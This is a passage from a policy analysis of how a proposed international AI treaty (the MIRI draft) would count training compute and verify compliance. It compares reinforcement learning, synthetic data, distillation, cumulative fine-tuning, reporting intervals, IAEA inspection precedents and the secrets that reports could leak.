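total compute = compute for updates × (1 + k ÷ 3)

| Answers generated per answer trained on | Share spent on generation | Total if the updates take 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 8 | 73% | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 12 | 80% | 5 × 10^23 |
| 27 | 90% | 10^24 |

Real runs may generate more than eight answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about one part training to four parts inference, apparently for reinforcement learning spread over many sites. That ratio corresponds to 12 answers in the table. Scoring can also add to the total. If a second model of the same size read all eight answers to judge them, the total in the example would rise from 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to about 6.3 × 10^23.

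The run in the example just fits within the MIRI limit on post-training if only the updates are counted, but it is almost four times the limit if generation is counted too. The MIRI definitions seem to support the higher count, because they treat reinforcement learning as one process and count the operations done. But they don't define where that process begins, so an operator could generate the answers on one cluster in March, train on them at another in April, and declare the work as inference followed by a small fine-tune.

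Under the European Commission's counting rules described earlier, the run would count as 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary model and 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP for judging systemic risk. An international agreement would need to use the higher count, since the lower one leaves out most of the compute.

Reinforcement learning also makes the link between chip-hours and FLOP less reliable. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, because generating text uses chips inefficiently. (Its appendix gives an even lower range, 1–10%.) At 50% utilisation, 280,000 H100-hours are enough for 10^24 FLOP, while at 10% they yield a fifth of that. Inspectors therefore couldn't treat low utilisation in a reinforcement-learning run as suspicious, so a dishonest operator could hide extra training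 in one. Reporting chip-hours separately for generation and updates would make this harder.

### Generated data and distillation

Synthetic data is training data that a model generates. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to pre-train an 8-billion-parameter model. Generation takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP and training takes 4.8 × 10^22. If the developer generated the data before the run, the MIRI definitions appear to count only the training, about a quarter of the total. Inspectors could still object to the method, because Scher and colleagues list data generation among the techniques that need to be on the whitelist.

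The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell such data apart from other public text. The same rule in a treaty would let one laboratory generate and publish a dataset for another to use, without either counting that compute toward a training total. Evading the limit this way would have a drawback, since every rival could use the published data too.

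Answers generated for customers are harder to classify if they later become training data. A company might answer users' questions for months and then train on the best answers. If all those answers counted, a service generating a trillion tokens a day with the 70-billion-parameter model would pass 10^23 FLOP in its first day. But excluding them all would let any developer call its data generation a service. Counting only the answers generated for training would require inspectors to determine the company's purpose, which they can't do by metering compute. Inspectors might instead count a standard amount of generation compute for every synthetic token in the training data, and require evidence from developers who claim to have used less.

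Distillation transfers a large model's abilities to a smaller one. The developer has the large model (the teacher) answer many questions and trains the smaller model (the student) to imitate it. The European guidelines do not count the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) treats the similar case of a large model generating data for a small one as an open question. Counting the teacher's training would make the MIRI ceiling unworkable, because every student of gpt-oss-120B would start with 5 × 10^24 FLOP counted toward its total.

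Distillation seems very small if only the compute used to generate the answers is counted. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Claude's size isn't public, but if each exchange contained 1,000 generated tokens and came from a model with 70 billion parameters, generating them all would take about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than a fifth of the MIRI reporting threshold, and the company serving the answers would see traffic much like any other customer's.

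Distillation could also weaken the limit on existing models. A developer barred from training DeepSeek-V3 for another 5 × 10^23 FLOP could, with inspectors' approval, use the same amount to train a new student model on DeepSeek-V3's answers. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated training data, the models that may produce it, or the subjects it covers. Once inspectors had confirmed that the developer trained on the data it declared, they could look for AI-generated data with software that detects AI-written text. Scher thinks the confirmation step needs more research.

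### Experiments below the threshold

Most experiments would be too small to report. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, which found that developers made about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100-equivalents is half the size at which a cluster must be registered, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the reporting threshold for a run.

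A large search for the best training settings counts as one run under the MIRI definition, but twenty experiments on twenty different ideas presumably count as twenty. There is some protection because many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so a developer who wants to know which ideas are worth using has to repeat the tests at a scale inspectors are more likely to notice.

Scher suggests that inspectors could check the code of all training jobs on registered clusters, including those below the threshold, for novel methods. Software could do most of the reading so that fewer secrets reach human inspectors. Automatic classifiers could also monitor chip activity for signs of experiments, but a permitted experiment and a prohibited one may use the chips in the same way.

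The European practice of leaving out failed experiments makes sense for measuring one model's compute, since assigning them to whichever model came next would be arbitrary. But the operator of a registered cluster would still have to explain the chip-hours those experiments used.

### Do successive fine-tunes add up?

Articles II and IV of the MIRI draft apply the limits to each run and contain no rule for adding runs together. An operator could fine-tune an open model with 9 × 10^21 FLOP, save the result, and fine-tune it again in the same way eleven more times. The total would be 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over the post-training limit, but none of the runs would require a report. Sixteen unregistered H100s could complete all twelve runs in about 79 days.

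Since the limit is meant to prevent large modifications, it would make more sense to apply it to the model's whole history after the agreement. Each new run would add to the total of the model it started from, which would be tracked with the identifiers and hashes described earlier. Pausing and resuming a run, or calling its second half a new project, would then not reset the total.

Counting training compute gets harder when a model moves from one company to another. Suppose company A releases a model before the agreement, company B fine-tunes it with 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and company C buys the result and plans to add another 6 × 10^22 FLOP. C would break a cumulative limit, but it can know this only if B gives it an accurate total. An inspectorate could keep these totals, because both runs are large enough to need approval. It would have no record of smaller runs unless operators of registered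 clusters also declared them. If a model's training history is unknown, the safest rule would be to refuse further large training runs until the owner could reconstruct that history.

When customers fine-tune a model through a cloud service, the company that holds the parameters is usually best placed to track the model's total training compute. The European guidelines similarly treat control over the parameters as an important factor in deciding who has modified a model.

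Cumulative counting would also affect harmless services. A hospital that updated its model every month with 10^22 FLOP would use up the allowance in ten months. It could avoid this by starting each update from the original model, so that only the latest round counted. But it would then have to retrain on any older material it wanted to keep.

### The European one-third test

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model normally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission confirms this threshold in its *General FAQ* and expects most fine-tuning to fall below it. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes, unless the original model poses systemic risk, in which case the company also takes on the extra safety duties.

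If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. An international register could use a similar default for models with missing records.

The test doesn't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, anything that developer later does to the model, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. This stops a developer from resetting its count by renaming the model. But because the test compares each modification separately with the original, three other companies could each add 30% in turn without any of them becoming the provider.

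A limit of a third of the original training compute would be far too high for the MIRI draft. For DeepSeek-V3, it comes to 10^24 FLOP, ten times the draft's post-training limit. But a relative limit treats models of different sizes more evenly, since training on the same text takes more compute for a larger model. The MIRI draft's fixed limit allows 240 billion tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model and 2.4 trillion for one with 7 billion parameters. A treaty could combine the two approaches by banning post-training above 10^23 FLOP or, say, 5% of the original compute, whichever is lower.

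As Ansari points out, European regulators have no independent technical way to check whether a developer has got around a threshold by fine-tuning or distillation.

### Compute outside the pre-training run

These questions matter more now that pre-training no longer takes nearly all of the compute. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. Around September 2024, developers found better ways to use reinforcement learning for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods give the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as an older one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

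GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend, the same level at which Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* set their ceilings.

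Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. It cites an estimate that compute for reasoning post-training can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon take up much of the training budget, and further growth would require a larger budget. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included.

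Experiments and other research seem to account for most spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai in slightly later periods. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These estimates have wide margins of error. They also measure spending rather than FLOP, and experiments probably make up a smaller share of FLOP because they tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

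Serving customers also takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, compared with $5 billion on research and development compute. The inference figure excludes Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models. Some newer uses of inference improve answers, for example by having a model reason for longer or choose among many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that this sometimes takes as much compute as a small training run.

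### Does this defeat a limit on each run?

If developers can improve a model through many small experiments, generated data and longer reasoning, they can keep every training run under the limit and still make dangerous progress. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as one trained above it, which threatens the whole approach of limiting training compute. For now, many of these techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute. *Beyond Training* describes a milder position, that training thresholds are useful as a first screen but are not enough on their own.

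Scher and colleagues concede part of this. They see early signs that AI progress may depend less on large training runs, but think their agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon. They also consider better use of inference or fine-tuning a major risk to the agreement.

Developers have already pre-trained and released dozens of models above the MIRI draft's ceiling, so anyone who wants a stronger model can skip pre-training and build on one of these. Governments could respond with a low limit on post-training, and the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP is probably its most important number. That limit would have stopped at least some of the progress since 2024. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, took about 4 × 10^24 in total. These figures are too rounded to subtract exactly,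 but the extra training probably exceeded 10^23.

Methods that use less compute could still fit under the limit. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* reports that very little training can be enough to make a model reason at length and improve it significantly. Negotiators could lower the limit to 10^22 FLOP without affecting most ordinary fine-tuning, but 16 unregistered H100s could then exceed it in about a week. To keep that time at the present 73 days, the register would have to include any cluster with more than one or two chips.

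Another response is to cap all the compute a developer uses for research in a year, including experiments, generated data and final runs. A developer would then gain nothing by splitting a run into parts. About 320 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in a year, so a government could enforce a 10^25 FLOP annual cap by allowing each developer a research cluster of that size and restricting the developer's other chips to serving customers. Inspectors could then rely largely on declared capacity and wouldn't need to classify every job inside the research cluster.

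They would still have to ensure that the customer chips weren't training models or generating data for the research cluster. Companies could multiply their allowances by splitting up, unless the cap applied to each country. The United States and China would then have to agree on national quotas. The cap might also restrain leading developers more than followers, who can copy methods that others have paid to discover. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

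## Should registered clusters report continuously or periodically?

How often a cluster should report depends mainly on how fast it could complete a prohibited run. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, quarterly summaries are frequent enough for a cluster of 100 H100s but almost useless for one of 100,000. The largest clusters would need continuous monitoring, but chips can't yet report securely by themselves, so inspectors, cameras and outside sensors would have to do much of the monitoring.

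### What the two models look like

Under periodic reporting, the operator updates its entry in the register every few months and files a summary of what its chips did. Inspectors check some of the summaries by visiting the clusters. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes such an audit for cloud companies. The company collects its allocation logs and billing records for the period, calculates each customer's FLOP with the hardware formula described earlier, and compares the total for all jobs with the chip-hours it billed. Cloud companies would probably have to share their figures, because a customer could rent from several at once.

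Under continuous reporting, instruments continuously record the cluster's activity. The readings might come from chips, power meters, cameras or network equipment, and might go straight to the inspectorate or into a log on site. Article VII of the MIRI draft requires "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage", which inspectors living near the data centre could provide without a live feed.

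*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about auditing companies, describes a low-tech and a high-tech version. In the low-tech version, auditors would work inside the company with the same access as its employees. In the high-tech version, the data centre would send out a small set of readings, agreed in advance, through a data diode. This device lets information flow only outward, so nobody could use it to send commands in.

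Most proposals rely more on inspectors than on instruments. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and only four include monitoring devices on or next to the chips.

### How long can inspectors wait?

Suppose an operator deletes its checkpoints and logs as soon as a prohibited run ends. To stop the run, inspectors need a report while it is still going, with enough time left to act:

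longest reporting interval = time to finish the run − time to check the report and respond

Inspectors would realistically need at least about a day to respond to a report. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any registered cluster within 12 hours, but they would first have to read the report and fly to that airport.

Visits follow a different formula. If they come at random times without notice, the chance that at least one falls during the run is:

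1 − e^(−run time ÷ average gap between visits)

For a 95% chance that at least one randomly timed visit falls during a training run, the average gap between visits has to be a third of the run's length. Visits on fixed dates would be much less effective, since the operator could pause the run and hide it before each one.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Longest reporting interval that leaves 24 hours to respond | Average gap between surprise visits for a 95% chance of catching the run |
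|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 8 months |
| 100 | 116 days | 39 days |
| 1,000 | 10.7 days | 3.9 days |
| 10,000 | 4 hours | 9.4 hours |
| 100,000 | None is short enough | 56 minutes |

These figures use the run times calculated earlier for 10^24 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, and assume that a report or visit always reveals a run in progress. The MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP makes the run times ten times shorter. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP makes them a thousand times longer, so a cluster of 100,000 H100s could report every 90 days and still leave inspectors almost four weeks before a run reached the ceiling.

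The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets the frequency of its checks in a similar way. Its staff estimate how long a state would need to complete each possible path to a weapon, according to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Paths of two years or less count as near term. Shorter paths, and those that use more sensitive material, get more frequent and intensive checks. AI inspectors would have far less time, because a large cluster could exceed the MIRI ceiling in an afternoon.

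### Stopping a run or proving it happened

If a prohibited run used 100,000 H100s, someone would have to notice it, decide that it was illegal and shut it down within 2.8 hours. Two governments would struggle to confer that quickly, so the shutdown would have to be automatic. Article VII allows for chips that the agreement's governing council can disable remotely. The usage allowance that Ansari describes, which is similar to the licensed quantities of FLOP mentioned earlier, needs no live feed. However, it would also shut down a customer-facing service that had used up its quota.

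Proving afterwards that a run took place requires only a record that the operator can't rewrite. For example, a power meter could log a reading every half-second and include in each entry a hash of the previous one. Anyone who changed an old entry would then have to change every later hash too. The operator could still replace the whole log, unless the latest hash had already reached the inspectorate or a sealed device. The cluster therefore has to send out a hash before the operator could finish a run and erase it from the log. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have to send one at least every 2.8 hours, and a cluster of 1,000 at least every 11 days. A hash is only a few dozen characters long, so sending one every minute would use almost no bandwidth.

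The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose would protect records of network traffic in a similar way. Inspectors also need to own the sensor, or at least seal it, because hashing a record doesn't make it true.

A sealed log may be enough for an agreement meant to give warning of large runs. It works less well for an agreement like MIRI's, where the model itself is the danger, because the operator may have copied the parameters before anyone reads the log. The log could still deter a state that expects inspectors to read it and other governments to respond.

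Inspectors also need access to the log. The Jerusalem Post reported on an agreement between the IAEA and Iran to replace cameras at a workshop in Karaj that makes centrifuge parts. Iran kept the recordings, so the agency couldn't look at them.

### What nuclear inspectors do

To show that such monitoring is routine, Scher and colleagues quote the IAEA's description of its surveillance, which mentions over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. These numbers are ten years old and come from *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016), an article in the agency's magazine that describes how the equipment supplements inspections.

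The network has hardly grown since. In 2023, the latest year with comparable figures available, the IAEA maintained 1,376 cameras and verified 26,000 seals. It monitored 165 facilities by remote data transmission, up from 159 in 2022 but less than a quarter of the 700 or more declared facilities that Scher and colleagues mention. Inspectors also spent 14,302 days in the field that year and carried out 3,136 verifications.

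Sending camera data remotely saves inspectors the trip to collect it and shows early when equipment is deteriorating. Where there is no connection, inspectors can review the recordings during a visit. The cameras have long-lasting batteries, three layers of cryptographic protection and housings that reveal tampering.

An AI inspectorate with the same capacity, 3,136 visits a year, could cover about 335 clusters of 100 H100s if it made a surprise visit to each every 39 days. Clusters of 1,000 H100s need a visit every four days or so, and it could cover only 33 of those. Sealed logs would let inspectors read three months of records in a single visit. At four visits a year, the same staff could cover 784 clusters of either size.

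### Cost and reliability

Monitoring is cheap compared with a large cluster. The IAEA's roughly 55,600 pieces of safeguards equipment cost it over €259 million. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, a cluster of 100,000 H100s costs around $3 billion, roughly ten times as much.

Staff would cost more than instruments over time. In 2022 the IAEA's safeguards work employed 858 people on a budget of about €178 million, including extra contributions, or about €207,000 per person. Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector on site around the clock would take about ten people, who would cost about €2 million a year at that rate. This annual cost is less than 0.1% of the purchase price of 100,000 H100s, about 7% of the price of 1,000, and about three times the price of the 24 in a university cluster.

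Reliability is a bigger problem for the largest sites. The IAEA reports more than 99.9% availability for its digital surveillance, electronic seals and other field systems, though it calculates this from failures per use, not from hours. A sensor that was down 0.1% of the time would miss 2.2 hours a quarter, which is most of the 2.8 hours that 100,000 H100s need to reach 10^24 FLOP. Two such sensors with unrelated faults would both be down for only about eight seconds a quarter. An operator could still disable both with one power cut, so the sensors need separate batteries and connections.

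Neither continuous nor periodic reporting works if the host country stops cooperating. Iran announced in June 2025 that it was ending cooperation with the IAEA, and removed cameras and other devices from its centrifuge halls, according to Georgia Tech. In February 2026 the agency stopped all field verification in Iran because of the military conflict, its director general told the IAEA's board (2026), and by June it had resumed only an inspection at the Bushehr power plant. A live feed at least reveals a refusal immediately, whereas under quarterly reporting a state could stop cooperating the day after filing and not miss a deadline for almost three months.

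### Which model would states accept?

Periodic reports are easier to accept because the operator decides what goes into them, but that also makes them easier to falsify. A live feed is harder to accept because it constantly shows a rival how busy the chips are, even if it reveals nothing else. A switch that lets foreigners turn the chips off is even harder to accept. Baker and colleagues advise caution about combining verification and enforcement in one device, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

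The START treaty is a precedent for sharing measurements between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share almost all the data that sensors transmitted during missile flight tests, along with any playback equipment and format details the other side needed to read it. Missile tests are occasional, however, while a data centre's instruments would report on a business that runs all day.

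Article VII allows different monitoring methods at different sites to make monitoring more acceptable. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that this might hurt the agreement if other states considered it unfair. This arrangement would also rely most on automated methods at the sites where a government is best able to defeat them.

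### What chips can report securely today

Anyone with access to an H100's firmware can reach its built-in counters. To report securely, a chip would have to protect these counters, sign each reading with a secret key and keep that key safe from the chip's owner. An owner who extracted the key could sign false readings.

| Source of data | State of the technology | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
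| Billing and allocation records | Cloud companies already keep them | Usable now (Ansari) |
| Inspectors and cameras | In use at nuclear sites | Usable now, given access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Power sensors and network taps | Need vetted designs and better analysis | Operators could add some versions to existing chips (Baker and colleagues) |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | Still a design | Under two years to design and test one version, then retrofitting (Scher and Thiergart) |
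| Signed readings from the chip itself | Counters exist but lack protection | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread (Ansari); 2 to 5 years, then 1 to 2 for retrofitting (Scher and colleagues) |

The two estimates in the last row are not fully independent, because both draw on the same 2024 report, *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Scher and colleagues use its figures for a capable state that might cheat in secret but would face serious consequences if caught. Aarne, Fist and Withers also thought less secure versions could be ready within months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. If work began in January 2027 and Scher and colleagues' estimates held, existing chips could start reporting securely between 2030 and 2034.

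The retrofitting estimate also assumes that inspectors know where the chips are, because an owner could simply decline to install new firmware.

Ansari argues that governance hardware only has to show evidence of tampering, the standard IAEA inspectors work to, rather than be impossible to break. This makes the hardware easier to engineer, but inspectors then have to examine it regularly. Even mature telemetry would therefore reduce the number of visits, not eliminate them.

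Until the technology is ready, an agreement would have to rely on continuous on-site monitoring or on the MIRI draft's rule that unverifiable chips are powered off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats powering off as a last resort, because losing the income from running existing models would make restraint much more expensive for states.

### Tiers by cluster size

With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the reporting intervals calculated above suggest four tiers:

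| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Reports | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 16–100 | Every 90 days | Sealed power log, read on surprise visits |
| 100–1,000 | Every week | The same, with a hash of the log in each report |
| 1,000–10,000 | Every four hours, sent automatically | Sealed power and network logs, with inspectors less than a day away |
| Above 10,000 | Live | Resident inspectors, several independent sensors and automatic shutdown |

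The MIRI draft's stricter limit on post-training would move every cluster up about one row in the table. With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the sizes in the table would be a thousand times larger, and even Colossus 2 would need to report only every few days.

Continuous reporting looks manageable for the top tier. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres have enough power to fall in that tier, which is two to eight times the number of facilities that the IAEA monitored remotely in 2023. Many of those data centres probably contain few AI chips, so the number of live feeds should be lower.

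The published proposals partly support tiers. Article VII varies the methods by how sensitive a cluster is and how likely it is to do AI work, and Scher and colleagues add that large data centres once used for frontier training might need closer monitoring. They suggest stages based on cluster size only for the deadline for declaring chips. Baker and colleagues focus on large-scale computing, which in effect leaves out small clusters. Tiers based on size would be easier to defend as fair than exceptions for military sites, because the same rule would apply to every country.

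The reporting tier should depend on all the chips that one operator could connect, because operators can spread a training run over several sites. If each site were counted separately, the table would require only quarterly reports from an operator with 100 clusters of 100 H100s each, although its chips together could reach the ceiling in 28 hours, or somewhat longer over slow links.

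## What secrets would the reports reveal?

Frequent, detailed reports make cheating harder, but they also reveal more about the clusters to the foreign government checking them. The government being checked might refuse them for that reason, even if it had no plan to cheat.

### Why a state might refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a negotiation between a state that might arm and a state that would monitor it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating. But it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement. The two states can agree only if:

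lowest detection probability that deters cheating ≤ highest detection probability that is safe for the monitored state

In this model, an agreement would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether the monitored state was complying. However tempting a violation might be, the state could let inspectors go anywhere at no risk.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden the programmes. That office also ran his personal security, at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it still had weapons.

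Britain resisted inspections in the 1930s because they would have revealed shortages. The Admiralty reported that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. A government whose AI chips often fail, or that has fewer of them than its rivals believe, would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

The naval treaties of the period avoided the problem because spies and newspapers could follow a battleship's construction. Outsiders can't observe how many FLOP a data centre uses for training, so a compute limit depends much more on the inspected state's cooperation.

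The amount of access that inspectors need also depends on the limit. Coe and Vaynman point out that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because cheating would change the balance of power less. A high training limit also needs less monitoring, because a prohibited run would take up far more of a cluster's time. The operator could therefore keep more of its other work private.

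### When permitted and forbidden work share a building

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare attempts to control 24 weapons technologies. They ask how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and how widespread the technology is in the armed forces and the economy. Widespread use makes inspections riskier, because inspectors are likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

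Nuclear technology is hard to sort into military and civilian uses, but it is separate from most other military activity. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal civilian nuclear know-how. They did not mention any risk to the rest of their defences, and states accepted intrusive inspections.

Agreements almost always failed when a technology was widely used and its military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, a combination that Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". For example, the United States and the Soviet Union failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and the Reagan administration thought inspections would expose too much about other American space systems. The Biological Weapons Convention, the only agreement reached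 on a dead-zone technology, still has no standing inspection system.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, but they are writing about military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in their code. A limit on training compute applies whatever a system's purpose. Their data also exclude components such as microprocessors and so don't directly test rules on chips, although they think most of the excluded technologies would also be in the dead zone.

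The August 2026 article in War on the Rocks places large clusters somewhere in between, which seems more accurate for a compute limit. Like missile silos, they are big and fixed in place. But their chips may serve customers, run research and analyse intelligence, much as a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

Governments could reduce the risk by moving secret work into separate buildings. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, including those where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this exemption because Iran might have rejected complete access as too dangerous. A similar exemption for military data centres would be hard to combine with a low training limit, since 10,000 exempt H100s could exceed 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours.

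### What each report gives away

| Report or record | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Register entry | Where the chips are, and which sites a state would depend on in a crisis |
| Training code and data | Unpublished methods and sources of data |
| Model checkpoints | The model itself |
| Workload declarations | How a country divides its chips between research, customers and military work, and how often its developers run experiments |
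| Interruptions and idle time | How reliable the chips are, and how much spare capacity exists |
| Stored prompts and answers | What customers, including government agencies, use AI for |

A leaked checkpoint would do the most immediate damage. The final checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Anyone who copied it would get the result of a 6 × 10^24 FLOP training run without doing the training. A stolen training method is less useful at first, but whoever obtained it could apply it to every later model.

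A rival could also calculate how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power. Suppose the register lists 100,000 H100s, and declarations show that 40% of them do research while the rest serve customers. At the speeds assumed earlier, the research chips would take 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, and all the chips together would take 12 days. The rival would then know how much time the government could save in an emergency by taking over the customer chips, and which buildings to sabotage to stop it from doing so.

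Companies would also object, because a leaked method would help their competitors even if it had no military value. The chemical industry successfully pressed for protection of its trade secrets when states negotiated inspections for the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Combining harmless-looking reports

An operator can leave a secret out of a report and still disclose it. Suppose the French company from the earlier example had declared its total FLOP and the number of training tokens but kept the size of its model secret. Anyone could calculate the size by reversing the six-FLOP rule:

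parameters = FLOP ÷ (6 × tokens) = 4.99 × 10^23 ÷ (6 × 10.4 × 10^12) ≈ 8 billion

If the company also declared its chip-hours, a competitor could work out its utilisation, which is a good measure of how well its training software runs.

Power readings can also reveal how many tokens a model processes in each training cycle, a number that developers choose through experiments. A competitor could calculate it from the readings if it knew the model's size and the number of chips. For example, at 40% of their rated speed, the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3 would perform about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in each 6.2-second cycle, enough to train a model with 405 billion parameters on about 17 million tokens.

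A rival could also combine the reports with information from outside the agreement. The War on the Rocks article describes estimating when a laboratory will finish its next model from narrow compliance reports, satellite images, hiring, publications and chip shipments. The rival could store the reports and analyse them again years later with better AI, so a government has to consider inferences that nobody can draw yet. Deleting old reports would reduce this risk, but nobody could confirm that a foreign government had deleted every copy. Inspectors would also need some old records to add up the compute used over a model's training history.

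### Proposed protections and their gaps

Inspectors who read code and data on site, under supervision, would find it difficult to copy a large file, but they could still remember what they read. A new training method may fit in a few lines of code, and under the MIRI draft the inspectors would include representatives of the rival government. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list interviews, document audits and possible code reviews as ways to inspect developers. They expect states' willingness to accept such measures to depend on how much the states distrust each other and fear AI.

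Hashes let an operator commit to a file without showing it. However, an inspector can test guesses about what the file is, for example by hashing the public parameters of DeepSeek-V3 and looking for a match. Operators can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing, and revealing that number only when the file is checked. The number of hashes could still show how busy a cluster was, unless the operator sent them at a constant rate.

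The operator's archive of hashed files is another risk. In the gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues, the operator has to keep the data centre's traffic for as long as the agreement requires, so a spy who broke into the archive could find years of customers' conversations.

Machines in a shared facility could check work by re-running it, without showing its contents to foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters guarded by both sides, but say these still have to be built. Each government would have to worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which concluded that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. China has particular reason to be cautious because American companies design most AI chips. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI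 Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) links Chinese scepticism about Western verification technology to a 2025 dispute over American lawmakers' suggestions for tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

Power sensors show when training starts and stops, and sometimes how the developer has set it up, as in the Llama example. They don't record the model's parameters or training data.

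An inspection system can also be built to report only whether the state complies. The United States and the Soviet Union partly did this under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty). The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory. It later devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles as they left a factory, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Inspectors also distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage, by measuring neutrons, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026).

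Help Net Security argues that AI offers no comparable physical signal. This is a fair objection to rules about a military model's behavior, such as whether it would escalate a conflict, but it applies less to limits on training compute, because training affects power use and network traffic.

The company Lucid Computing is developing software that would run in a protected area of the chip and answer only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the chip is training a model. Free Times, which relies largely on the company's own claims, notes that the method can't find hidden data centres and needs the inspected side's cooperation.

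Even yes-or-no answers can together reveal a lot. If inspectors could ask whether a training run exceeded a threshold, and choose a new threshold each time, ten answers would narrow the run's size to about a thousandth of the original range. To prevent this, an agreement would need to fix the questions in advance.

Someone also has to keep the underlying evidence confidential. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that sees everything but reports only on compliance. The agency proposed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes close to this. The MIRI draft's inspectorate offers much less protection because it would share what it learned with both governments. A third party works only if both states trust it to report violations and to keep spies out. The United States, for example, reportedly used UNSCOM, the United Nations body that inspected Iraq, to gather intelligence.

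### Does better analysis make the problem easier?

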